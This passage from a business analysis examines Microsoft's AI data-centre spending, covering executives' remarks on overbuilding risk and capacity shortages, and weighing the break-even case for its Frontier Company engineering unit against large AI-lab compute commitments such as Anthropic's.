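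In July an analyst asked how Microsoft would cope if the industry built too much. Hood replied that processors are the largest part of the cost and arrive fairly quickly after an order, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand weakened. It could also delay new buildings. These measures would limit future overbuilding but would not help with processors Microsoft has already bought. Nadella added that everyone was reading a book called *1873*, the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic, and that Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad".

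Hood said in October, however, that demand still exceeded supply and that some computing capacity from outside suppliers would arrive late. That shortage weakens the case for spending to create more demand. If Azure could sell all its capacity anyway, an engineer who persuades an insurer to run more agents may only take computing from another customer, leaving Microsoft's total revenue almost unchanged. The break-even calculation would then be far too optimistic.

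Shortages affect some products more than others, and they may not last. A Copilot seat brings in $30 a month even if the user needs little computing. Microsoft expects to roughly double its capacity in two years, and a project that starts now may not reach full use until much of the new capacity is available.

Nadella's main answer is that Microsoft needs many different customers. He said in October that selling a lot of capacity to four customers for a few quarters was "not a business as far as I'm concerned", and that winning ordinary companies as customers would take a decade. The Frontier Company fits that plan because its engineers work with banks, drug makers and manufacturers, whose spending is less likely to disappear all at once.

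But Microsoft still earns far more from a few AI laboratories than the Frontier Company could bring in soon. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much it uses. That averages nearly $7 billion a year. The Frontier Company needs $3.8 billion in total to break even, on the most favourable assumptions.
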